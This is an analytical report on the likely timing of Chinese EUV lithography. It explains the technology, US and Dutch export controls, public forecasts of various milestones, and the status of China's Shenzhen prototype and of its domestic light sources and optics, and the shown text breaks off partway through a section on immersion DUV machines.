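# When China might build its own EUV lithography machines, and what each date would mean for US strategy

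## What an EUV machine does and why China cannot buy one

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the patterns of computer chips using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). Chipmakers use it for the finest layers of their most advanced chips, including the processors that train and run AI models. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines, and it has never shipped one to China. Chinese engineers are trying to build their own, and estimates of when they will succeed run from 2028 to the 2040s. These estimates often refer to different achievements, which are hard to tell apart without some idea of what the machine does and which parts are difficult to build.

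A lithography machine uses light to copy the pattern of one chip layer from a mask onto a silicon wafer. The mask is a plate that holds the pattern at a larger size, and the wafer is coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, compares the process to developing a photograph. After exposure, the chipmaker bakes and develops the resist, etches away the material it no longer covers, strips off the remaining resist and starts on the next layer. One chip takes up to 100 exposures, according to ZEISS's *The light behind the digital age*, and a wafer can spend six months in the factory, or fab. Most layers do not need EUV, and chipmakers still print them with older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025.

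### From tin droplet to wafer

The machine makes EUV light from molten tin. A generator shoots tin droplets about 25 micrometres across into a vacuum chamber at 70 metres per second, and a laser hits each one twice. A weak pulse flattens the droplet, and a much stronger one turns it into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. The plasma gives off EUV light. ASML's *Light and lasers* puts the rate at 50,000 droplets a second. ZEISS gives 60,000, probably for newer machines, and a plasma temperature of about 220,000°C.

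Nearly everything absorbs this light, including air and glass, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has about 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, and the small reflections from these layers add up to a strong one. A large collector mirror gathers the light from the plasma. The illumination system then shapes the beam and sends it to the mask, which is a mirror with the pattern on it. The projection optics shrink the image of that pattern onto the resist on the wafer.

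Even so, these mirrors reflect at most 70 percent of the light. ASML's standard machines have four mirrors in the illumination system and six in the projection optics. Counting the mask, light is reflected eleven times after the collector. If each reflection keeps 70 percent of the light, about 2 percent reaches the wafer (0.7^11 ≈ 0.02). At 65 percent, 0.9 percent does, so a newcomer whose mirrors were five points worse would get less than half as much light to the wafer. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* reports that ZEISS removed one mirror from the illumination system for ASML's newest type of machine. At 70 percent reflectivity, that lets about 40 percent more light through.

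Because so little light reaches the wafer, the power of the source largely determines how many wafers a machine exposes per hour (its throughput). The resist needs a certain dose of light, and a brighter source delivers it sooner. ASML specifies 220 wafers an hour for its current standard machine. It has shown that it can raise source power from 600 to 1,000 watts under customers' operating conditions, and it expects to reach about 330 wafers an hour by 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026). Throughput would rise proportionally less than power, presumably because the machine also spends time loading, measuring and moving each wafer.

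EUV machines also have to be fast for a chipmaker to profit from them. Peter Kürz of ZEISS, interviewed in World of Photonics' *Hitting a golf ball on the moon*, put the threshold at about 125 wafers an hour; in 2014 the machines processed ten. A government that wants the chips for reasons other than profit can use slower machines if it covers the losses.

Inaccurate mirrors limit output less visibly, because a bump on a mirror sends light to the wrong place and the wafer leaves the machine on time but with bad chips on it. ZEISS says that if one of its mirrors were the size of Germany, the largest deviation from the ideal shape would be 0.1 millimetres. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* makes the same comparison but gives 1 millimetre. Even a correctly polished mirror warms up as it absorbs light. Temperature changes of thousandths of a degree can distort it by nanometres, and distortions that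 small can ruin chips, so actuators have to correct the optics continually. A stronger source makes this harder, so a developer cannot raise the power without also changing the optics.

A fab also needs the machine to have high uptime, the share of hours in which it is fit to run. Tin debris from the plasma would soon foul the collector, so ASML blows gas across it to turn the tin into gaseous compounds and carry them away. Collectors now typically last well over a year, Bits&Chips reports. A laboratory can tolerate a machine that needs cleaning every few days, but in a fab each stoppage holds up all the equipment that comes after it.

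A machine's output of working chips depends on its wafers per hour multiplied by the share of time it runs and by its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese machine exposes 60 wafers an hour and runs half the time, while an ASML machine exposes 220 and runs 90 percent of the time. Including downtime, they average 30 and 198 wafers an hour. If the Chinese machine's yield is also half as high, replacing one ASML machine takes about 13 Chinese ones, even though both print the same pattern.

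### Immersion DUV and multipatterning

Chinese fabs do have DUV machines, many of them from ASML. The most capable kind, immersion DUV, uses light of 193 nm and keeps a thin layer of water between the last lens and the wafer. How fine a machine can print follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. It cannot exceed 1 in air, and the water raises it to 1.35. The factor k₁ covers everything else engineers can improve in the process, and for dense lines in a single exposure it has a theoretical floor of 0.25. ASML gives 38 nm as the smallest feature for 193 nm light, which implies a k₁ of about 0.27, so engineers can barely lower it further. A standard EUV machine reaches 13 nm with a numerical aperture of only 0.33 and a k₁ of 0.32, which is further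 above the floor.

To print finer features with immersion DUV, chipmakers use multipatterning, which repeats exposure and etching steps on a single layer. In the simplest version, they split the pattern between two masks, print and etch one half, coat the wafer again and print the other half in the gaps. In another, they print coarse lines, deposit a film on the side walls of each line and then remove the line, leaving the film as a pair of lines at half the spacing. Doing this twice quarters the spacing. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, used multipatterning for its first 7 nm chips in 2018.

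But each extra pass adds deposition, coating, baking and etching steps, and often another mask, and any of these steps can introduce a defect. ASML says a single EUV exposure requires fewer masks and process steps and improves yield. ASML has a commercial interest in this claim, but the leading chipmakers could choose either method and moved their finest layers to EUV.

Multipatterning also requires more accurate overlay, which is how closely each exposure lines up with earlier ones. Neighbouring lines from the same mask keep their spacing, but when they come from two masks, an alignment error of a few nanometres narrows one gap and widens the next, and in the worst case two wires touch.

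Defects reduce yield more on larger chips, and AI processors are about as large as chips get. In the simplest model, defects fall on the wafer at random and the share of good chips is e^(−A×D), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90 percent of phone chips of 1 square centimetre work, but only 45 percent of AI processors of 8 square centimetres do. If the defect density doubles, those shares fall to 82 percent and 20 percent. Real losses are smaller than the model implies because chip companies can switch off the faulty parts of a large chip and still sell it.

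### Nodes, and why AI processors gain from finer ones

A node is a generation of chip manufacturing, such as 7 nm or 5 nm. The number once matched a length on the chip, but it is now a label. For example, chipmakers make chips of the "3 nm" node with EUV machines that print features of 13 nm. Companies also label their nodes differently, so one firm's 5 nm process may not be equivalent to another's. A new node usually fits more transistors in the same area and uses less energy for each operation.

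AI processors benefit from both the extra transistors and the lower energy use. Most of their work consists of multiplications and additions done in parallel, so more transistors translate fairly directly into more arithmetic. The most advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of AI processor, now hold more than 300 billion transistors each. Energy matters because a data centre has limited electricity and cooling. According to ZEISS, chips made with EUV use around 30 percent less energy than the last generation made with 193 nm light. VerWey wrote in 2024 that all of the most advanced AI chips at the time contained semiconductors made with EUV. Older chips can do the same calculations, but it takes more chips and more electricity.

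### One seller and its suppliers

ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV machines and 279 DUV machines in 2025, according to its *Financial performance*. It competes with Canon and Nikon of Japan in DUV but has no commercial competitor in EUV. ASML largely assembles parts made by other companies. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and contains 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers, according to VerWey, and ASML reportedly makes only 15 percent of it in-house.

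Three suppliers matter most. The German company ZEISS is the only source of the mirrors and other optics, and ASML tells its investors that without ZEISS it would effectively have to stop doing business. TRUMPF, also German, builds the laser that hits the tin. ASML has owned Cymer, a light-source specialist in San Diego, since 2013.

To use an EUV machine, a fab also needs masks, photoresist and mask inspection equipment from other specialist suppliers. In VerWey's table of suppliers, the blank plates for EUV masks come from two Japanese companies, AGC and Hoya. Of the seven photoresist makers in the table, three are Japanese and four are American, though a Japanese firm owns one of the four. A handful of firms in Japan and the United States make the mask inspection equipment. A Chinese EUV machine would not by itself replace any of these products, so a fab running one would still need all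 of them or Chinese substitutes.

### The export controls

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Washington had no direct way to stop the $150 million sale, because its rules covered foreign goods only if US components made up more than 25 percent of their value, and an audit found that the machine fell below that threshold. It lobbied the Dutch instead. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale, and Rutte later received an intelligence report at the White House. The licence expired unused on 30 June 2019, and the Dutch did not renew it. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making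 advanced chips, and required Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced Chinese fabs. It tightened these rules in October 2023 and December 2024. The Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines in September 2023 and added two older immersion models a year later. Chinese customers could still buy plenty of DUV equipment, and they accounted for 36 percent of ASML's sales in 2024 and 29 percent in 2025. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would press allies to match the American restrictions.

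Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had raised with ASML's leaders the worry that China might have secretly obtained an EUV machine. Shah, Dey and Peverieri report in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* that ASML replied it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component specially designed for one. The logistics favour ASML's account. VerWey writes that a machine travels in 40 containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Whoever received it would then have to keep it running without ASML's engineers and spare parts. Expertise is much easier to move, and a team of former ASML engineers built the Chinese prototype that Reuters revealed in December 2025.

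## Deciding which achievement to date

The Chinese prototype produces EUV light but had made no chips by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James 2026). China therefore already has EUV on a loose definition, but on a strict one it will have EUV only when its fabs make advanced chips in large numbers on Chinese machines. ASML took about 14 years to get from the first stage to the second. At least eight achievements are called "getting EUV". ASML and its partners reached them on the following dates, according to VerWey's history and *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a June 2026 analysis by the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project.

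| Achievement | What has to work | When ASML or its partners got there |
|---|---|---|
| EUV light | A source, and mirrors that reflect its light | First images in 1986, by Japanese researchers |
| Integrated prototype | Source, optics, mask and wafer handling in one machine | Demo tools, 2006 to 2008 |
| First exposed wafer | A readable pattern in the resist | 2008 at the latest |
| First working chips | Layers that line up and conduct as designed | Test chips in 2008 |
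| Machine fast enough for a factory | High throughput and uptime | NXE:3400B, 2017 |
| Volume production | Tolerable yield, month after month | 7 nm in 2019, 5 nm in 2020 |
| Large fleet | Serial manufacture of the machines | 48 machines sold in 2025 alone |
| Supply chain free of foreign parts | Home-made optics, lasers, masks and resist | Never |

ASML assigned a small team to build a prototype in 2001. In 2006 it shipped its first demo tools to research centres in Belgium and New York State, and the New York centre used its machine to make the first EUV test chips in 2008. A Samsung research facility received the first preproduction machine, the NXE:3100, in 2010, at a price of $120 million. VerWey says ASML shipped its first production system in 2013, whereas AI Futures Project counts the NXE:3400B of 2017 as the first machine for high-volume production. The later date seems right, because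 EUV machines were still processing only ten wafers an hour in 2014. Samsung and TSMC began using the NXE:3400B commercially in 2019.

A prototype is weak evidence that volume production will follow soon, or at all. People in the industry repeatedly mistook an early achievement for a sign that the later ones were close. EUV LLC, a consortium that Intel led from 1997, expected a system ready for fabs in 2004. When that date passed, ASML, Nikon and Canon promised customers production-ready machines by 2009, ten years too early. Nikon and Canon never delivered one. Canon left in 2009. Nikon had said in 2007 that its first two EUV machines would go to Intel and a Japanese joint venture, which put it only about a year behind ASML's demo tools, but it gave up in 2011. ASML ran short of cash, and in 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC committed $6 billion in exchange for shares to keep the work going.

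China may also reach these points in a different order from ASML. ASML's machines had to earn money for their owners, so speed came before volume production. A Chinese fab with state backing could start volume production on slow machines and wait years for fast ones. According to AI Futures Project, the Chinese prototype also reportedly contains components salvaged from older ASML machines, so whether it counts as "domestic" depends on whether the definition allows foreign parts.

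Announcements about single parts or single specifications are even harder to place on the list. In March 2026, three months after Reuters revealed the prototype, the heads of several Chinese chip companies wrote that Chinese institutions had made breakthroughs in EUV light sources, wafer stages and optics, but that combining them into a complete system remained unsolved, according to The Business Times' *China's top chip bosses urge supportive policies to create 'China's ASML'*. They evidently did not regard the prototype as a complete system. Line width alone does not determine a machine's place on the list either. A machine from Hangzhou uses an electron beam to draw lines 8 nm wide, finer than the 13 nm of a standard EUV machine, but it draws the pattern point by point, and CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* concludes that it is far too slow for high-volume production.

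### How wording moves the forecasts

Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. AI Futures Project points out that ASML had machines that fit this description from 2006 to 2019. China arguably has one now. Even if the prediction comes true, we would learn little about when Chinese fabs will use EUV. Several other public forecasts have the same weakness.

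The earliest dates come from *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023), a question on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public. In January 2025, the median of 22 forecasts was 5 November 2027. During the second half of that year, the median ranged from June 2027 to April 2028. By June 2026, with 33 forecasters, it was 12 May 2027, which is now five months away.

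These dates make little sense as forecasts of volume production. In August 2025 the forecasters put a quarter of their probability on dates before 16 September 2025, only weeks away, when nobody had reported even a complete Chinese machine. They were presumably thinking of a prototype. The question requires a "fully functional EUV lithography machine", and AI Futures Project objects that a single prototype might qualify many years before any commercial machine exists. Yet the question was still open in June 2026, half a year after Reuters revealed a Chinese prototype, so that machine has apparently not been enough. Forecasters therefore have to guess what Metaculus will accept as well as what Chinese engineers will build.

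Metaculus' *Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV* comes much closer to what matters for policy. Its forecasters gave a 90 percent chance of this happening before 2033 in September 2025, and 87 percent in June 2026, when there were 51 of them. But the title doesn't specify who built the machine. Metaculus' *Will a Chinese-made ArFi lithography machine be used in volume production anywhere* (2023), a related question about immersion DUV (abbreviated ArFi), does specify the builder, so the omission may be deliberate. If imported machines count, a Dutch decision to resume exports could resolve the EUV question as yes without any Chinese machine. The 87 percent is therefore safest to read as an upper limit on the probability these forecasters would give for Chinese-made machines. The title also sets no node, so a 7 nm process with a few EUV layers would seem to qualify.

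*Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (DerMannOhneEigenschaften, 2023), a similar question on the same site, requires only that a Chinese firm put a machine on the market. Forecasters gave this 80 percent in September 2025, ten points below the forecast for volume use. The lower figure seems odd, since a fab cannot use a Chinese machine that does not exist. The forecasts could still be consistent, because imports count towards volume use or because Huawei might build machines for its partners and never offer them for sale. The two small groups of forecasters may also just have differed. By June 2026 the forecast for marketing was 90 percent, higher than the one for volume use.

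Another Metaculus question covers which nodes Chinese fabs will reach in volume before 2030. In June 2026, forecasters gave an 85 percent chance of 5 nm or below and a 75 percent chance of 3 nm or below. SMIC has been trying to reach 5 nm with immersion DUV and multipatterning, so reaching these nodes would not show that China had EUV.

The US think tank RAND defined the achievement more carefully. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024), a crowd of forecasters gave a 45 percent chance that, before 2030, a Chinese organisation would produce EUV machines that expose at least 90 wafers an hour. Machines used only for research, prototyping or demonstration would not count. The forecasts date from October and November 2024, and nobody will update them, because the RAND Forecasting Initiative has since closed. RAND also never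 scored them, so participants had less reason to be careful.

China could meet even this question's criteria while still some way from volume production. The threshold of 90 wafers an hour is below the 125 at which, according to Peter Kürz of ZEISS, a chipmaker makes money. The criteria also set no minimum for uptime, yield or the number of chips, and they do not exclude foreign parts. Ying Yi Dang, the RAND fellow who helped develop the question, was interested in a much larger goal. In an interview with the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Dang defined indigenisation as China building the equipment to make enough logic and memory chips for 100 percent of its advanced AI needs. A single Chinese factory with a few adequate machines would satisfy the forecast question but leave China far from that goal.

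The RAND and Metaculus numbers are hard to reconcile. If China has a 45 percent chance of building a factory-speed machine before 2030 and an 87 percent chance of reaching volume production before 2033, and volume production requires such a machine, then even if China misses the first deadline, it must have at least a 76 percent chance of doing both in the following three years ((0.87 − 0.45) ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.76). This is possible, since ASML took two years from the NXE:3400B to its first commercial use, but few people who doubted the first deadline would be so confident about the second. The numbers would conflict less if volume production on imported or slow machines counted. The Metaculus figure was already 90 percent three months before Reuters reported the prototype, so that news does not explain the conflict.

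In *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*, RAND later compared its crowd with a panel of experts. The panel used the Delphi method, in which experts typically give estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, then revise. According to a third-party summary, ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026), the two groups named similar factors, and the experts were slightly more accurate and stressed how little time China had. The summary doesn't give the panel's size or probabilities.

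We can infer little about EUV from that result, because the EUV deadline was still more than three years away when the comparison appeared in May 2026. Only a companion question had come due, on whether China would produce immersion DUV machines capable of 140 wafers an hour before 2026. The crowd's forecast for that was 25 percent in early November 2024, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. China seems to have missed the deadline, since in September 2026 the bank UBS still expected high-volume production of such machines to take another two to five years, as TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports. Any panel that had given less than 25 percent would have scored better, but one question is not enough to show whether experts or crowds generally forecast better.

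Manifold, where people bet with play money, has had several markets on Chinese EUV, and their odds are noisy. In April 2025, *Will China have a commercial, domestically-built EUV machine* stood at 10 percent for the end of 2026 and 26 percent for the end of 2027. A yes required a machine that could mass-produce chips and was assembled in China by a Chinese company or the government. Another Manifold market gave China a 56 percent chance of "inventing" a domestic version of ASML's machine by January 2030. Three months later, *Will ASML remain the world's only producer of EUV machines* stood at 74 percent for the end of 2026, implying a 26 percent chance of a rival. A rival counted only once its machines had been used in commercial chip production, and although it could have come from outside China, no other country had a likely candidate. Traders therefore gave 26 percent to a harder achievement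 than the one they had put at 10 percent for the same deadline, probably because the two markets had few traders. Manifold's *Will China deploy domestic EUV sub-7nm chips for major tech*, which opened around December 2025, was stricter still and excluded any EUV machine that depended on imported components in critical ways.

In the oldest of these exercises, a 2021 survey with seven respondents, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked when China would develop an internationally competitive photolithography industry. AI Futures Project calls this wording vague. A Chinese toolmaker that supplied every fab in China but sold nothing abroad might never count as internationally competitive, though it would have ended China's dependence on ASML. The survey also predates the American controls of October 2022. More usefully, the experts rated skilled people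 as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment, about as important as investment, access to blueprints and access to existing machines for study combined.

Some of the disagreement would remain even with better wording. TrendForce reports that UBS thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade. Since a prototype already exists, UBS must mean something closer to a commercial machine. If the Metaculus forecasters also have Chinese-made machines in mind when they give an 87 percent chance of volume use before 2033, their forecast contradicts UBS's.

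### Why volume production is the date to use

For AI policy, the most important date is when China becomes able to make many more good AI processors than it otherwise could. Volume production at 5 nm or below on Chinese EUV machines is the first achievement on the list that brings this about. Fabs can already make 7 nm chips with immersion DUV, so adding some EUV layers to a 7 nm process would lower costs and raise yields but would not make a new node possible. AI Futures Project chooses the same milestone for similar reasons.

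The achievement needs a precise definition before anyone can forecast it. The machines must be Chinese-built but may contain foreign parts. Production must be large and sustained, but it can be unprofitable and use slow machines. An early date means volume production by the end of 2031, a middle date means 2032 to 2036, and a late date means 2037 or later, or never.

Volume production is also harder to fake or misjudge than the earlier achievements. A laboratory can announce a light source, and outsiders cannot check how long it runs. Chips that reach customers in large numbers leave far more evidence. But volume production comes late, and a government that waited for it before acting would lose years of warning.

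Two more achievements come after volume production. One is a large fleet of machines, which could take years to build. The size of the fleet determines how many chips China gets. The other is freedom from foreign parts, which determines how long the United States and its allies keep any leverage. A Chinese EUV fab that still used Japanese photoresist would remain exposed to export controls, as AI Futures Project notes, so that leverage could continue after volume production starts.

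The date of the first working chips, which Beijing reportedly wants by 2028, matters more when the user needs few chips and cost is no concern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one Chinese machine exposes ten wafers an hour, as ASML's did in 2014, and runs a quarter of the time. It would make 1,800 exposures a month. VerWey cites an ASML estimate of nine EUV steps for a 7 nm chip; if a finer chip takes 12, the machine could finish 150 wafers a month. At a poor 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the simple yield model predicts that 61 percent of 1-square-centimetre chips would work, but only 2 percent of 8-square-centimetre AI processors. With roughly 600 small chips or 60 large ones to a wafer, the machine could produce about 55,000 working small chips or about 165 working AI processors a month. Switching off faulty parts would make some more of the processors usable, but AI developers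 buy them by the hundred thousand.

A supply of 55,000 chips a month could be plenty for a radar, satellite or missile programme. An analyst concerned with a small military run should therefore date the first working chips, provided that the weapon needs something better than the 7 nm chips China can already make without EUV. The same date matters to diplomats. CSIS describes how Huawei launched a phone with a Chinese-made processor during a visit by the US commerce secretary, as apparent proof that the controls had failed, although the chip fell short of the publicity. China could use a first EUV chip in the same way, and allied governments might start to doubt the controls years before a Chinese fab produced such chips in volume.

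## Where Chinese lithography stands at the end of 2026

China has one known EUV prototype, several experimental light sources much weaker than ASML's, and a handful of immersion DUV machines that its fabs are testing. Outsiders have had almost no chance to examine any of them. Most public information about the prototype comes from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, and most performance figures for the light sources come from the groups that built them. Patents, company records, government contracts and auction listings are firmer evidence, but they show who is working on what, not how well it works.

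### The Shenzhen prototype

Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that a team of former ASML engineers finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), the machine is crude and fills nearly an entire factory floor. The team first tried and failed to match the size of ASML's machines, which are about as big as a school bus, then made the prototype many times larger to get more power. By December 2025 the machine was generating EUV light but had not produced a working chip.

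It is less clear whether the machine has exposed a test wafer. James, citing Reuters, writes that it has not, but Reuters' sources said only that it had not produced working chips.

People close to the project told Reuters that 2030 is a more realistic date for first working chips than the government's target of 2028. Reuters contrasts 2030 with analysts' expectation that China would need a decade to match the West. Matching the West is much harder than producing first working chips, so the insiders and the analysts may disagree less than it seems.

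The project depends heavily on former ASML staff. Reuters' sources said reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without them. Many are recently retired engineers born in China, who know the technology and have fewer professional ties to lose. They work under false names and have identity cards in those names. China began aggressively recruiting chip experts from abroad in 2019. Signing bonuses start at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), according to policy documents Reuters reviewed.

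The team gets many of its parts by salvaging older ASML machines and buying from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through chains of intermediary companies. Two sources said the prototype also contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Reuters checked part of this account against listings on Alibaba's auction site, which show that older ASML lithography equipment was still being sold in China in October 2025. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while a camera above each desk records the work, and those who succeed get a bonus.

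*ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that physical access to a machine speeds up learning about components and reveals some design choices, but does not supply the experience of making thousands of parts work together, the relationships with suppliers or the ability to maintain the machine. The prototype fits this argument so far. Former employees and old parts were enough to produce light, but almost two years later nobody has reported a chip made with it. The supply of salvaged parts is also limited, so China cannot build a fleet of machines this way.

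James mentions separate reports of a prototype that was built around an intercepted light source from ASML's subsidiary Cymer and has made no chips either. These reports could describe a second machine or the one in Shenzhen.

Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes involved, according to three of Reuters' sources, and its chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders on progress. The sources say thousands of engineers are working on the project. James puts the number at more than 3,000 researchers and says Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest maker of lithography machines, handles system integration. Huawei keeps its teams isolated from each other, and one source said they do not know what the other teams are working on. Even the insiders who gave the 2030 date may therefore see only part of the project.

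The closest thing to official confirmation of a Chinese EUV programme came from Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer devices business. On 29 September 2026, he told international media that EUV equipment is key to making advanced chips and that China is developing it but still relies on DUV for now. Huawei published a summary on 6 October. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为余承东：中国正研发极紫外光刻设备* notes that Yu did not describe the project's progress or give a timetable. His remarks confirm that a programme exists, which few people doubted, and make it unlikely that Huawei was already getting chips from an EUV machine in any quantity.

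### Light sources

Several Chinese groups have published or advertised results for EUV light sources, but their numbers measure different things. ASML measures power at the intermediate focus, the point where the collector mirror concentrates the light and the source hands it over to the rest of the machine. A newcomer may instead measure all the EUV light that the plasma gives off. The two are related as follows:

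power at the focus = laser power × conversion efficiency × share of the light that reaches the focus

Conversion efficiency is the share of the laser's energy that becomes EUV light of the right wavelength. Much of that light never reaches the focus. The plasma emits light in all directions, and the collector catches only some of it. The collector then absorbs part of what it catches, and gas absorbs a little more on the way to the focus. In a made-up example, if the collector catches three-quarters of the light and reflects half of that, and the gas absorbs a tenth of the remainder, about a third of the light reaches the focus.

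| Group | Method | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Lin Nan's team | Solid-state laser on tin | 3.42% conversion efficiency |
| Zhao Yongpeng's team, Harbin Institute of Technology | Electric discharge, assisted by a laser | About 100 W |
| Langdao Silex, Shanghai | Laser on tin droplets | More than 15 W |
| ASML, for comparison | Carbon dioxide laser on tin droplets | About 600 W at the focus |

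Langdao Silex, a start-up founded in 2024 by alumni of a Tsinghua University plasma laboratory, showed its EUV source at a Shanghai industry fair in autumn 2026 but did not switch it on. The company claims an output of 15 W, which Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* suspects was measured at the plasma rather than at the focus. The company's other specifications support this. At 2 percent efficiency, a 1,000 W laser produces 20 W of EUV light. The collector would have to deliver three-quarters of that light for 15 W to reach the focus, and EUV mirrors reflect at most 70 percent. Langdao says its efficiency exceeds 2 percent, so a focus measurement can't be ruled out, but it would require an efficiency much higher than advertised. If the 15 W was measured at the plasma and a third of the light reaches the focus, the source delivers 5 W, about half of what ASML's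 demo tools had in 2007.

Langdao also claims more than 100 hours of continuous operation. Tom's Hardware calls this very impressive for a source at this stage, though nobody can verify it. A fab needs far more, since ASML's collectors typically last over a year. According to the Russian-language report *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026), the company's staff at the fair estimated that series production was three to five years away, with higher power and long-term stability as the main tasks. That report also lists the investment arm of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, among the backers. Tom's Hardware expects the source to suit only development tools during those three to five years, because Cymer took about six years to get from 11 W to between 125 and 150 W.

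The Harbin result is the highest of the Chinese power figures. James reports it as EUV output but doesn't specify where the team measured it, so the power at the focus could be much lower. The Harbin source makes its plasma with an electric discharge. ASML used discharge sources in some early machines, but its modern machines all use lasers.

Lin Nan's 3.42 percent efficiency is respectable, but below the roughly 5.5 percent that James says commercial use requires. An efficient source can still be very weak if its laser is small. If a third of the light reaches the focus, delivering 600 W there requires 1,800 W at the plasma. That takes a laser of about 33 kilowatts at 5.5 percent efficiency, or about 53 kilowatts at 3.42 percent. A bigger laser can therefore make up for the lower efficiency, if Chinese engineers can build one that also hits 50,000 droplets a second for months. They may not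 need 600 W either. ASML's machines entered commercial production with sources of about 250 W, which would require a laser of about 22 kilowatts at Lin's efficiency.

Reuters and James disagree about where Lin works. Reuters describes Lin as ASML's former head of light source technology and places the team at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It cites eight patent filings on EUV light sources in 18 months. James calls Lin a professor at Beihang University in Beijing and gives no source. Given the patents, the Shanghai institute is the safer attribution for this work, though Lin may have moved since or hold both posts.

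In November 2026 another start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about 50 million yuan ($7 million), mainly from the Singaporean fund Vertex Ventures. EUVIC's founder, Zhai Tianqi, says the company has built China's first engineering prototype of a laser-driven EUV source, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). Langdao had already exhibited one, so "first" must depend on what counts as an engineering prototype. EUVIC's design differs from ASML's. Like Lin, the company uses solid-state lasers, so it would not have to copy TRUMPF's carbon dioxide laser. It replaces the single large collector with an array of smaller mirrors and widens the nozzles that release the tin so that they clog less often. Wider nozzles presumably also make larger droplets, and so more debris. EUVIC uses a flow of hydrogen and a film of carbon nanotubes to protect the mirrors.

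Researchers at Tsinghua University want to make EUV light without tin. Their scheme, steady-state microbunching (SSMB), would circulate electrons in a ring 100 to 150 metres in circumference, while a laser packs them into bunches so short that the light from each electron adds up. James describes it as still an academic project. SSMB would remove the debris problem and might supply plenty of power. But a fab would have to be built around an accelerator, and its scanners would need the same mirrors, masks and resist as any other EUV machine.

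### Optics, masks and resist

Optics seem to be holding the prototype back more than the light source. Two of Reuters' sources said that it lags behind ASML's machines largely because researchers have struggled to obtain optical systems like those of ZEISS. The main Chinese developer of such systems is the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, another part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. One source said the institute got EUV light into the prototype's optical system, which allowed the machine to start working in early 2025, but that the optics still need significant refinement. In March 2025 the institute, evidently well funded but short of people, advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates and research grants of up to 4 million yuan.

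Reuters' sources gave no figures for the reflectivity or accuracy of the Chinese mirrors, both of which matter as much as the light source's power. More power cannot compensate for inaccurate mirrors. Even if all of Harbin's 100 W reached the focus, it would be equivalent to only 44 W in an ASML machine if each mirror reflected 65 percent of the light instead of 70.

China is also far behind in the materials that an EUV fab consumes. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026), also by James, puts Chinese suppliers' share of photoresist for immersion DUV at under 1 percent, and EUV resist is newer and harder to make. In 2025 the trade publication eeNews Europe listed masks, resist and pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off a mask, among the things China still had to develop to use with a scanner.

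The weak light sources may matter soonest for developing materials such as resists. Chemists need EUV light to test an EUV resist, but only a little. Tom's Hardware lists resist development, mask inspection research and optics work among the uses for Langdao's source, and EUVIC says its prototype can already be used for resist development and defect inspection. If these companies succeed, Chinese suppliers could work on materials while other teams are still building the scanner, which would shorten the time between completing a working machine and using it in a fab.

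### Immersion DUV machines

China's progress with immersion DUV is easier to follow. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported on 27 July 2026 that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion machines and planned to produce about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. Two days later, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), cited one unnamed person who identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group.

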